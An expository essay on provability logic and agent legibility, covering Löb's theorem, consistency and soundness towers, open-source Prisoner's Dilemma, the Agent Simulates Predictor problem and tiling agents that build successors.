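# Committing to weaker reasoning so that other AIs can rely on you

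## What does it mean for one AI's reasoning to be legible to another?

An agent's reasoning is *legible* to another agent when that other agent can justifiably rely on its conclusions or predict its action. In the theory of agents that reason by formal proof, "justifiably" means that the relying agent can prove, from its own axioms, that relying is safe. Extra reasoning power does not make an agent more legible and can make it less so. An agent that starts from more axioms proves more theorems, but an agent with fewer axioms may be unable to show that the extra ones are true.

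Suppose that agent A reasons in a stronger system than agent B and announces a theorem φ. B can check line by line that each step of A's proof follows from A's axioms. But if the proof uses an axiom that B lacks, B has established only that A's system proves φ. To conclude φ itself, B also needs the premise "if A's system proves φ, then φ is true", which B's own system cannot in general prove. One proposal is that A should commit to a weaker system that B can prove sound, for any reasoning A wants B to rely on.

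AI researchers use "legible" in several related senses. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses it for how well the people who study and build an AI can understand the concepts inside it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) applies it to language models: a weaker model that has to work with a strong model's written reasoning should be able to digest it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) comes closest to the logical sense with "legible (easy-to-verify) cooperation", meaning cooperation that a given opponent can verify with the proof search available to it. Whether a program is legible in this sense depends on which opponent is reading it.

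### Consistent systems and sound systems

A *formal system*, or theory, is a set of axioms and rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A *proof* is a finite sequence of formulas that passes this mechanical check. The usual example of a formal system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. It consists of a few basic facts about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus induction for every formula of the language. One system is *stronger* than another if it proves everything the other does and more.

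A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its theorems carry no information. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true, which for arithmetic means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove false statements.

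PA can be extended with the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Gödel's method of coding assigns a number to every proof, so arithmetic can express this axiom as the claim that some number codes a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, no such number exists, so the axiom is false and the extended system is unsound. The extended system is still consistent, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute it and thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem (below) rules out.

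The mistake in this system can mislead an agent in practice. A program could check 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first number that codes a PA proof of a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that this program will stop, but the program runs forever. An agent that relied on the system would wait forever for the program to stop, and would never find a contradiction in the system.

### Why no such system proves its own soundness

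As Levine explains, PA ⊢ φ is an assertion, made from outside the system, that a PA proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic expressing that some number codes a proof of φ, so it can appear as a line in PA proofs. The consistency of the system under discussion is expressed by ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Let T be a system that meets the conditions above and contains enough arithmetic to reason about proofs (PA has more than enough).

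- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.** If T is consistent, then T does not prove its own consistency. In symbols: if T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.
- **Löb's theorem.** If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then T proves φ. In symbols: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem answered a question that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that, surprisingly, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only in the trivial case where it already proves φ, even though every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers.

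Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's in three steps, which Levine compresses into a footnote:

1. Suppose that T proves its own consistency, ¬□⊥.
2. Denying a statement is logically equivalent to saying that it implies a contradiction. So T also proves □⊥ → ⊥.
3. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ. The theorem therefore gives T ⊢ ⊥, and T is inconsistent.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows how strange Löb's theorem is using the Riemann Hypothesis, which nobody has proved or refuted. The claim that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true seems harmless. But if PA could prove that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the Riemann Hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

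A system of arithmetic T cannot express its own soundness in a single sentence, so logicians use a schema, an infinite list with one entry □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ") for each sentence φ. If T proved every entry, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove every φ, including contradictions, so no consistent system of this kind proves its own soundness.

This result explains B's predicament. Suppose B reasons in T, A reasons in a stronger system S, and T can prove that S proves everything T does. If T proved S sound, it would prove "if S proves φ, then φ" for every φ. It would then also prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, and the argument in the previous paragraph would apply. Even if A and B share every axiom, B cannot in general infer φ when A reports having proved it but doesn't show the proof.

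Two different systems also cannot each prove the other sound unless they are inconsistent. Suppose T₁ and T₂ do. For any φ, T₂ proves "if T₁ proves φ, then φ", and T₁ can prove that T₂ has this theorem. Since T₁ also proves that T₂ is sound, T₁ itself proves "if T₁ proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T₁ then proves every φ, so it is inconsistent. Trust based on proof can therefore run only from a stronger system to a weaker one.

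These results concern only derivability inside a particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that they leave open whether a conclusive argument of another kind could establish the system's consistency. An agent might also settle for confidence short of proof. Levine describes logical induction, a method by which a computationally bounded agent assigns something like probabilities to sentences it has not yet proved or disproved. Such an agent could think it very likely that a stronger system is sound and act on that. It would be taking a risk, whereas the agents considered so far demand a guarantee.

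### Two towers with similar names

If a system cannot prove its own consistency or soundness, one can add the missing statement as an axiom. The new system is stronger but still cannot prove its own consistency or soundness, and repeating the step produces a tower of systems. Two such towers matter here, and their notation is easy to confuse.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a sequence of formal systems, PA+n. The sequence starts with Peano arithmetic (PA), and each later system adds the axiom that the one before it is consistent. If □ means "provable in PA", then PA+1 adds ¬□⊥, PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, and so on, with one more □ each time.

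The other tower, T+α, consists of soundness statements and can start from any suitable theory of arithmetic T. T+1 adds to T the soundness schema for T, which contains the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. T+2 adds to T+1 the soundness schema for T+1. The index α is an ordinal, and the ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers. T+ω combines the axioms of all the finite stages, and T+(ω+1) adds the soundness schema for T+ω. In general, T+α contains the soundness schema for every T+β with β smaller than α. The ordinals have to be computable so that an algorithm can recognise the axioms.

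When the base theory T is PA, "PA+1" could mean the first step of either tower, and these are very different systems. Substituting ⊥ for φ in the soundness schema for PA gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is the consistency of PA. Substituting □⊥ gives □□⊥ → □⊥. Together these imply ¬□□⊥, the axiom that distinguishes PA+2 in the consistency tower. Repeating this argument shows that the first step of the soundness tower proves the axioms of *every* PA+n in the consistency tower.

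It follows that PA+1, in the consistency sense, cannot prove PA sound. If it did, it would prove ¬□□⊥, which expresses PA+1's own consistency. So an agent that reasons in PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, but it cannot accept every conclusion of an agent that reasons in PA without seeing the proof. Whether an agent higher in a tower of theories can trust one lower down therefore depends on which tower it is.

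### A game in which reliance pays

The standard test for agents that reason about each other is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with no later round in which to reward or punish each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

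| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, because it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Two players who reason this way get 0 each, although both would prefer the 2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

The argument for defection assumes that the other player's action stays fixed when a player changes their own. In an *open-source game*, the players are programs that read each other's source code before acting, so what one program does may depend on what the other program is. The program FairBot, for example, cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Against an opponent that always cooperates, switching from cooperation to defection raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3. Against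 FairBot, the same switch lowers the payoff from 2 to 0, because FairBot no longer finds a proof and defects too. Defection still dominates as an action, but a program's designer can no longer infer that a program that always defects is the best one to submit.

Duclaux and colleagues assume that the proof system is sound, so a successful search certifies how the opponent behaves. Without soundness, a program could accept a false proof of cooperation and end up with −1. When the opponent's reasoning is illegible, a program can fail to find a true proof of cooperation. It then forgoes the 2 for mutual cooperation and, if the opponent responds in kind, gets 0.

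### Trusting a conclusion and predicting an action

B may want to *trust a conclusion*, treating φ as true because A has proved it, or to *predict an action*, knowing what A will do however well or badly A reasons. Prediction is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs depend only on actions. But an agent that wants to build on another's mathematics needs the theorems to be true.

B can predict what A will do without trusting A's reasoning. If A's program is quick enough, B can run it and see its output. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a successful simulation is itself a concrete computational proof of the simulated program's behaviour. If A reasoned in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, for example, B would be right not to rely on A's theorems being true, but could still establish by simulation that A cooperates. Conversely, B may have a proof that A's system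 is sound without knowing which theorems A will prove before it must act, or what A will do with them.

The two needs also require different guarantees. Consistency is enough to rule out errors about the action of a program that halts, but for conclusions in general, B needs soundness. Suppose that a program halts and cooperates. PA can prove that it does, since a complete record of a finite run can serve as a proof, so a consistent system that contains PA cannot prove that the program defects. Even PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent makes no errors about such programs. Its false theorem was about a program that never halts.

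Sometimes B must also be able to *prove* consistency before it can make a prediction. Suppose a program cooperates if PA proves, with a proof of any length, that an unconditional defector will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The program will defect, because PA proves that the unconditional defector defects, and a consistent system does not also prove the opposite. But Barasz and colleagues note that PA cannot rule out a PA proof of the opposite, since an inconsistent PA would prove everything. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot predict this simple program. PA+1 can rule out such a proof, so adding an axiom that PA is consistent, without one that it is sound, is enough to make the program legible.

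## How does adopting a weaker proof system make an agent legible?

A weaker proof system cannot prove that a stronger one is sound. The proposal is therefore that the stronger agent should switch to a third system whenever it wants the weaker agent to rely on it. This third system must be weak enough for the weaker agent to prove it sound.

Call the stronger agent A₁ and its system T₁. The agent that is to rely on it is A₂, which reasons in T₂. T₁ is sound, and T₁ proves that T₂ is sound. A₁ now picks a system T₃ that T₂ proves sound, and uses only T₃ for the reasoning it wants A₂ to rely on. For everything else it keeps T₁. When A₁ announces a theorem φ under this restriction, A₂ can argue as follows:

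1. A₁ announces only what T₃ proves, so T₃ proves φ.
2. T₂ proves "if T₃ proves φ, then φ".
3. Therefore φ.

A₂ never has to see the proof. A₁ loses no reliability by accepting the restriction, because T₁ also proves T₃ sound. T₁ can prove that T₂ has the theorem in step 2, and can infer from this that the theorem is true. A₁ might well have announced the same φ without the restriction, but the restriction changes what else A₁ could have announced. A₂ has to be able to vouch for everything A₁ could announce before it can accept any one announcement without seeing the proof.

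The restriction to T₃ is useful when the proof is too long to send or check, or when A₂ must decide now whether to rely on conclusions A₁ has yet to reach. If A₁ can send the complete proof and A₂ has time to check it, T₃ is unnecessary, because any proof from T₂'s axioms will convince A₂ line by line.

### Why the stronger agent ends up below its counterpart

T₂ itself would not work as T₃, even though A₂ already accepts all of T₂'s axioms, because a consistent T₂ cannot prove its own soundness. It also cannot prove the soundness of any larger system that it can show to contain T₂.

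T₃ must therefore lack something that T₂ has. In the tower of soundness statements, if A₂ reasons in T+3, it has as axioms that T, T+1 and T+2 are sound. If A₁ reasons in T+5 and wants A₂ to rely on it, the highest stage A₁ can use is T+2, one level below A₂. If A₂ reasons in PA, with no soundness axioms, A₁ has to go lower, for example to PA with induction only for formulas up to some fixed complexity. PA can prove that each of these fragments is sound, but it can't prove the single statement that all of them are.

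### A₂ must also know about the restriction

Step 1 of A₂'s argument assumed that A₁ announces only what T₃ proves. A₁ cannot establish this by saying so, because A₂ has no reason yet to believe what A₁ says. If A₁ used T₃ but A₂ could not tell, A₂ would be no better off than before.

A₁ can meet this second condition by adopting the restriction early in its computation. A₂ can then run A₁'s program up to that point and observe the change. A₂ does not need to trust T₁ to do this, because a record of a finite run proves what the program did. A₂ must also see that nothing later in the program lifts the restriction. This holds, for example, if A₁ hands control to a routine that searches only for proofs in T₃. Such a check is easy to describe when A₂ can read the code, and harder in most other settings.

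A₂ needs only enough computing power to follow A₁ to the point where A₁ adopts the weaker proof system. A₁'s later computation can be far too long for A₂ to run. An agent could also adopt a weaker system so that its own successors can use its stored results, but a game between two separate agents shows more clearly what the restriction achieves and how much it leaves to the other agent.

### Newcomb's problem

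The game is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. A player faces two boxes and may take either the second box alone or both. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor, usually called Omega, expected the player to take only that box ("one-box"), and nothing if Omega expected the player to take both ("two-box"). In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy described Omega as either very smart or equipped with a huge computer. She pointed out that brains obey the laws of physics, so a big enough computer could in theory predict everything a person does.

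| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the second, whatever Omega has put in it. The same argument favours defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet if Omega predicts correctly, players who take only the second box leave with $1,000,000, while players who take both leave with $1,000.

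Omega need not be very accurate for this to matter. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice the player makes. The player's expected payoff is 1,000,000p dollars conditional on taking one box and 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − p) dollars conditional on taking both, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 0.5005. Philosophers still disagree about whether players should choose by these conditional expectations. A player who regards the contents of the box as fixed, and considers only what the choice will cause, takes both.

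### When the Agent can simulate the Predictor

The usual version of Newcomb's problem gives Omega far more computing power than the player. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem that reverses this, called Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP). Vladimir Slepnev published it with a formal model in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). In the discussion there, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same difficulty.

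In ASP, the Agent has enough computing power to run the Predictor's program to the end. The Predictor cannot run the Agent's program to the end, but it can reason about that program in general terms, and it knows that the Agent's reasoning is sound. Suppose the Agent runs the Predictor and learns whether the second box holds the million. Either way, taking both boxes then gains it $1,000 more than taking only the second, so it takes both. The Predictor can work this out, so it leaves the second box empty, and the Agent gets $1,000.

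A less powerful Agent might have done better. If it couldn't find out what the Predictor had done, it could have reasoned that an accurate predictor fills the box for agents who take only that box, and left with $1,000,000. Simulating the Predictor gives the Agent true information about the prediction, but it also makes the prediction look independent of the Agent's choice.

The same difficulty arises in a game without boxes that Slepnev also described. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) discuss it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* retells it. A human and an agent that can simulate the human completely each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. An agent that simulates the human and treats the result as given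 will write 10 minus the human's number. A human who knows this can write 9. The agent's best reply is then 1, so the player with more computing power gets a ninth of what the other gets.

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought ASP was badly posed. One objected that a predictor should respond only to the player's strategy, meaning the choice it makes on each observation, and not to how the player arrives at that strategy. ASP breaks this rule because two players that both take one box may face different predictions if one calculates for longer than the other. Another reader objected to the Predictor's "epistemic advantage" over the Agent. The Predictor knows that the Agent's system is consistent, but giving the Agent a matching axiom about the Predictor would make both systems inconsistent.

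Accepting the first objection would exclude much of what makes legibility interesting. An agent that others must understand cannot assume they will respond only to its final output, because they may not have time to compute it. The second objection raises a real issue, and a formal comparison of two cases shows how much it matters.

### Two cases that differ in who can vouch for whom

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 post by the pseudonymous contributor orthonormal, has a proof-searching agent face a proof-searching Omega. One player uses PA and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger and prove PA sound. The post then swaps the two systems. In both cases the player with PA has more computing power. It can search without limit, while the player with ZFC can search only proofs up to some length N.

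Omega looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both. It acts on whichever it finds first, and leaves the second box empty if it finds neither. The agent searches its available proofs up to four times, first for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then for $1,000 and finally for $0. It takes the action named in the first such proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none.

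**The agent reasons in ZFC, and Omega reasons in PA.** The agent's limited search always ends, so PA can prove what the agent does by tracing its run. If the agent takes one box, PA therefore proves that it does. ZFC also proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that the agent takes one box, the agent does. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. This lets the agent prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.

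If ZFC is consistent, the agent's first pass cannot find a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If it did, the agent would take both, PA would prove that it does, and Omega would leave the million-dollar box empty. The payoff would then be $1,000, and ZFC would prove both the original claim and its negation. So the first pass fails, the second succeeds, and the agent takes only the one box, which contains the million.

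**The agent has PA, and Omega has ZFC.** Now Omega's search is limited, so the agent can prove in PA what Omega will do. If Omega fills the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If Omega leaves it empty, the best outcome the agent can prove is $1,000 from taking both, so it also takes both. Omega finds a short proof of all this in ZFC and leaves the box empty.

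In the second case, the agent cannot prove that Omega's system is consistent. A comment on the post suggests that taking both boxes may then be the right response, because an agent with no assurance that the predictor reasons correctly has no particular reason to expect an accurate prediction. The comment still describes the result as worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would lead to $0 rather than $1,000,000, although an agent that reliably took one box would have received the million.

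The comparison changes two things, though. The successful agent has axioms that justify trusting Omega, and it has too little computing power to simulate Omega to the end. We can separate these effects by giving the agent ZFC and a search long enough to simulate an Omega that uses PA with a short search. This agent can trust Omega's system completely. But it can also prove what Omega has done, so by the reasoning of the second case it takes both boxes whether the second is full or empty. Because PA is sound, Omega cannot have proved that the agent would take only one. The second box is therefore empty, and the agent gets $1,000. Trusting the predictor's axioms does not help an agent that keeps computing until it can prove what the predictor did.

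### Attempts to repair the Agent

Most work on ASP has looked for a better Agent. An Agent with plenty of computing power could decide after using only a small fraction of its available steps, which would let the Predictor follow the calculation to its end.

It is difficult to build this restraint into the decision procedure of an agent that acts on proofs. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one reader asked what would happen if the Agent proved that using any proof longer than some length leads to only $1,000. Such a proof would give the Agent a good reason not to use longer proofs. But the formal agents of the time acted on whatever proof about their payoffs they found, and had no rule for disregarding a proof because relying on it would lower their payoff.

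It is also hard for the Agent to choose when to stop reasoning. It must stop early enough that the Predictor can prove what it will do, but late enough to have established that the Predictor will make no mistake. If the Predictor reasons in a stronger system, the Agent's axioms do not settle whether it will make one. The Agent would have to check that the Predictor's limited search produces no false result, and by the time it finished, the Predictor might well be unable to prove what the Agent does. A limited form of Löb's theorem makes it doubtful that any stopping point meets both requirements.

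An Agent that uses probabilities only needs to think the Predictor's system is likely enough to be sound, rather than prove it, and the threshold of 50.05 per cent is low. One family of proposals therefore has the Agent commit to an output partway through its computation, based on its probabilities at that time. The Predictor can observe this commitment without running the rest of the computation.

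These proposals run into a problem when the Agent can predict its own behaviour. Suppose it is nearly certain that it will take one box. To evaluate the alternative, it considers what would follow if it took both. Taking both would be so surprising that the most likely explanation might be a fault in the Predictor's axioms, in which case the $1,000,000 box could still be full. Taking both might then appear to be worth $1,001,000, for a reason unrelated to its real consequences. The method seems safe only if the Agent is not too sure of its own behaviour, and that uncertainty would be a serious handicap when it has to plan several decisions ahead.

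Some variants of the problem make early commitment harder. Suppose the Agent gets nothing unless it prints a full simulation of the Predictor before naming its choice. It could still fix its choice first and then print the simulation, as long as the Predictor can prove that nothing computed in between will change the choice. But to see that this is worthwhile, the Agent must be confident in advance that its simulation will be correct, so it may have to delegate the simulation to a simpler routine that it can analyse. Early commitment is harder still if the rules of the game are encrypted with the simulation as the key, because the Agent then cannot know that committing early is a good idea until it has done the computation it should have avoided. It could resolve not to use the result when it chooses, but no one seems to have a general rule that would tell it to do so.

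#### What logical inductors do

Logical induction seems well suited to such problems because it assigns probabilities to unproved sentences. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* tests an agent built on it in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. In each round, the agent takes either 5 or 10. It gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the predictor expected it to take 5. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent, so neither has more information than the other.

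The agent occasionally explores to learn what its less favoured action would bring, and neither its own inductor nor the predictor can foresee which action it will take. On those rounds the prediction is the same whether the agent takes 5 or 10, so 10 always gives a slightly larger reward. The agent learns to take 10 nearly every time, the predictor learns to expect this, and the agent misses the large reward.

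A much more powerful predictor would also foresee the exploratory rounds. Taking 5 in such a round would then bring the large reward and taking 10 would forfeit it, which would remove this source of error. But in ASP the Predictor has less computing power than the Agent, so we should not expect an agent that learns from its own experiments to learn to take one box.

A logical inductor, however, can come to trust a more powerful logic to some degree without a proof that the logic is sound. It may therefore already expect the Predictor to be right at an early stage, and the agent can use those early beliefs to choose the policy it follows later. Deciding how early a stage to use is still a matter of judgement. Asymptotic decision theory, one of the approaches indexed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, gets this problem right but does badly on others.

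### A repair from the Predictor's side

The proposal about weaker systems comes at ASP from the other end. It treats the Predictor as the agent that needs to be legible. In the terms used earlier, the Predictor is A₁ and the Agent is A₂. The Predictor knows that the Agent's system is sound, and the Agent has no comparable knowledge of the Predictor's. Suppose also that the Predictor would like the Agent to take one box. It can then proceed as follows:

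1. Early in its run, the Predictor commits itself to a weak system that the Agent knows to be sound.
2. The Agent simulates the Predictor up to this commitment and stops there.
3. The Agent concludes that the prediction will be right. If it takes one box, the million will be there, and if it takes both, the second box will be empty. It takes one box.
4. The Predictor, having made its commitment, simulates the Agent until the Agent announces its choice. It predicts the same choice and fills the box.

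The steps are listed in order of explanation. In the game, the Predictor fills the box before the Agent chooses, and the simulated Agent in step 4 goes through steps 2 and 3 inside the Predictor.

Two programs that simulate each other would normally never finish, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. Here the Predictor makes its commitment before it starts to simulate the Agent, and the Agent stops simulating the Predictor once it reaches that commitment. Suppose the Predictor commits at step 100 and can run for 10,000 steps in total, while the Agent can run for a billion. The Agent simulates 100 steps, reasons for another 2,000 and announces its choice. Ignoring the overhead of simulation, the Predictor reaches that announcement after about 2,200 steps, well within its limit. The Agent's higher limit doesn't matter because the Agent stops long before reaching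 it.

The Predictor loses very little by using the weak system in this case. It only has to run a program and conclude that the program will give the same output when run again. PA is enough for that, and so are much weaker systems. The Predictor no longer relies on knowing that the Agent's system is sound, which had made its reasoning hard for the Agent to accept.

The commitment also makes it easier for the Agent to decide when to stop. Previously, the Agent had to keep running until it could rule out mistakes by the Predictor. Now it can use its own axioms to show that the Predictor's system is reliable, so a short argument is enough. This matches the favourable case in orthonormal's comparison, where the agent could show that Omega's axioms were reliable, but the Agent keeps its greater computing power.

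### What the repair assumes

The repair needs a Predictor that wants the Agent to take one box, whereas Newcomb's problem normally leaves Omega's motives unspecified. Wanting to be accurate would not be enough, because the Predictor in the unrepaired problem already expects, correctly, that the Agent will take both boxes. A Predictor that had to pay the Agent with its own money would have no reason to cooperate, since it would lose $1,000 if it were illegible and $1,000,000 if it were legible. The repair therefore offers little guidance on how an Agent should deal with an indifferent or hostile Predictor. It fits cases in which the stronger reasoner also gains from being relied on, as both players do when they cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

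The repair depends more heavily on the Agent's restraint. The Predictor's commitment doesn't prevent the Agent from simulating further and finding out what is in the box. If the Agent would do this, the Predictor's simulation of it will either run out of time or show that it takes both boxes, and the million will not be there. The Agent's program has to make it stop at the commitment, and the Predictor has to be able to see that it will. So the repair still needs part of what the attempts to improve the Agent were trying to supply. It gives the Agent a definite place to stop and a good reason to be satisfied there, but it doesn't supply a general rule for telling when further computation would do harm.

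An Agent that limits its own reasoning can succeed even without the Predictor's help. Suppose the Predictor uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent to search for a proof that the Agent takes one box, and fills the box if and only if it finds one. The Agent reasons in PA and cannot prove the Predictor's system sound. But if the Agent stops after a small number of steps, its whole run is short enough for the Predictor to find a proof of what it did. The Agent can see this and conclude that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It doesn't need to rule out the Predictor proving falsehoods, since a false proof could only cause the Predictor to fill the box when it should not.

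That argument works because this Predictor looks for only one kind of proof and the Agent is content with a guaranteed million. An Agent that compares its options also needs to know what happens if it takes both boxes, so it has to rule out a false proof that would fill the box anyway. If the Predictor searches for proofs of either action and acts on the first it finds, a false proof could also leave the box empty for an Agent that takes only one. The Predictor's weaker system solves both problems by letting the Agent be sure that the prediction will be correct. Its role in ASP is still narrower than the four steps above might suggest, because the early stop, not the weaker system, makes a prediction possible.

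Finally, the Agent must be able to use that assurance in its decision. An Agent that considers only what its action will cause takes both boxes, because the Predictor has already either filled the second box or left it empty. It may do so even while convinced that the Predictor is right and that the second box must therefore be empty. Soares and Fallenstein argue that standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an idealized decision procedure, and they point to two relevant ideas. One is policy selection, in which an agent chooses a rule for responding to its observations before it makes them. The other is the study of logical counterfactuals, which concern what would be the case if a given program had produced a different output. An Agent that successfully applies either idea can treat the Predictor's simulation and its own decision as two runs of the same program, so that settling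 the output of one also settles the output of the other.

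## Can an agent stay legible to its own successors?

An agent that can rewrite its own program or build its replacement must decide whether to rely on the successor it creates. It can choose how that successor will reason, which it could not do for a stranger. The successor must also decide whether to rely on the earlier results it inherits.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the problem of building successors. An agent *tiles* if it is willing to build successors that share its important properties, and those successors are willing to do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles across a floor.

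### The Löbian obstacle

Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* (2013) explains the problem in plain language. A parent agent with some goal considers building a child that takes an action only after proving in system T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing. The parent also reasons in T, and by reading the child's program it can prove that if the child takes an action, then T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is in fact safe, the parent would have to assume that T is sound, which T cannot prove. The parent therefore cannot approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, even though it would act on the same proofs itself. This failure of trust is usually called the Löbian obstacle, the name used in LessWrong's *Tiling agents*.

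The parent could avoid the obstacle by checking each of the child's proofs in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule this out with their Vingean principle, which says that a parent should not need to know exactly what its child will do. If the parent can work out the child's every action beforehand, the child is hardly more capable than the parent. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver similarly distinguishes between accepting one particular judgement by another agent and affirming every judgement it might make, which is harder.

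The parent cannot list the child's actions, so it needs a slightly more general form of the soundness schema: for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x). This form works at every stage of the tower T+α.

The parent can still build a child whose system is weak enough for the parent to prove sound. An agent that reasons in T+5 can build one that reasons in T+4, which can build one that reasons in T+3. After five generations, the successor reasons in T and cannot approve another agent that uses T or anything stronger. Soares compares this shrinking capacity for trust to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens as cells divide.

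### Counting down without a fixed limit

One answer is to start the countdown from an infinite ordinal. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. After all of those comes ω·2, later ω·3, and after every ω·n comes ω². There is no largest ordinal, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends. For example, no ordinal comes immediately before ω, so a step down from ω has to land on a finite number, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

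Let the agent at step t reason in T+α_t. Its axioms already include the soundness of every lower stage, so it can pick any smaller ordinal as α_{t+1} and give its successor the corresponding system. Here is one such descent:

| Step | The agent's choice | Ordinal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts | ω·2 |
| 1 | Picks ω+1000 | ω+1000 |
| 2 to 1,001 | Goes down by one each time | ω |
| 1,002 | Picks a million | 1,000,000 |
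| 1,003 to 1,001,002 | Goes down by one each time | 0 |

This descent lasts 1,001,002 steps, but the starting point ω·2 did not fix that number. At step 1 the agent chose only how long it could wait before naming a final limit, and it named the limit at step 1,002. It could have picked far larger numbers both times. Starting from ω·3 would have given it one more such choice. Starting from ω² would have let it begin by choosing how many of these choices to have.

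A finite starting point is enough for an agent that only needs to last a long time. An agent that began at T+10¹⁸ and replaced itself once a second would last more than 30 billion years. Infinite ordinals help an agent that cannot say in advance how many replacements it will need.

### The hydra game

The agent also needs an easily computed rule for choosing the next ordinal. The hydra game, which the logicians Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris published in 1982, provides one that produces enormously long descents. A hydra is a finite rooted tree whose heads are its tips. On turn n, Hercules cuts off one head. If the head grew directly from the root, nothing grows back. Otherwise, the hydra grows n copies of what remains of the branch that carried the head, beside the original.

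Hercules cannot lose, even when the hydra seems to be winning. To prove this, we assign the ordinal 0 to every tip. We assign every other point the sum, with the largest terms first, of ω^β for each point directly above it, where β is that point's ordinal. A cut that triggers regrowth replaces one power of ω with n+1 copies of a smaller power. Any finite number of these copies adds up to less than the larger power, so the ordinal at the root falls with every cut.

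Suppose a hydra starts as an unbranched stalk of three segments, and Hercules always cuts a head as close to the root as possible.

| After turn | Ordinal at the root |
|---|---|
| 0 | ω^ω |
| 1 | ω² |
| 2 | ω·3 |
| 3 | ω·2+4 |
| 7 | ω·2 |
| 8 | ω+9 |
| 17 | ω |
| 18 | 19 |
| 37 | 0 |

This game ends after 37 turns. A game that begins with a stalk of four segments starts at ω^(ω^ω) and lasts for too many turns to write down, even as a tower of exponents of any practical height. An agent that starts there can read each successor's ordinal off the hydra's current shape. It needs only a little bookkeeping in the early turns, and in practice it would never reach the end.

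### What the later generations lose

Soares knew that the descent could start from an infinite ordinal but still thought the approach untenable, because each child would be a weaker mathematician than its parent. His example is the hydra game. For any fixed height, PA can prove that Hercules beats every hydra of that height, but it cannot prove that he beats hydras of all heights. Adding PA's soundness schema makes this provable, because PA proves that it has a proof for each height, and the schema then implies that Hercules wins at every height.

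To prove that every battle stops, the agent needs to know that PA is sound. Soares's walkthrough attributes the extra power to knowing that PA is *consistent*, but a consistent system can still wrongly prove that some process stops. The agent gives up the general theorem when it steps down from PA with the schema to PA alone.

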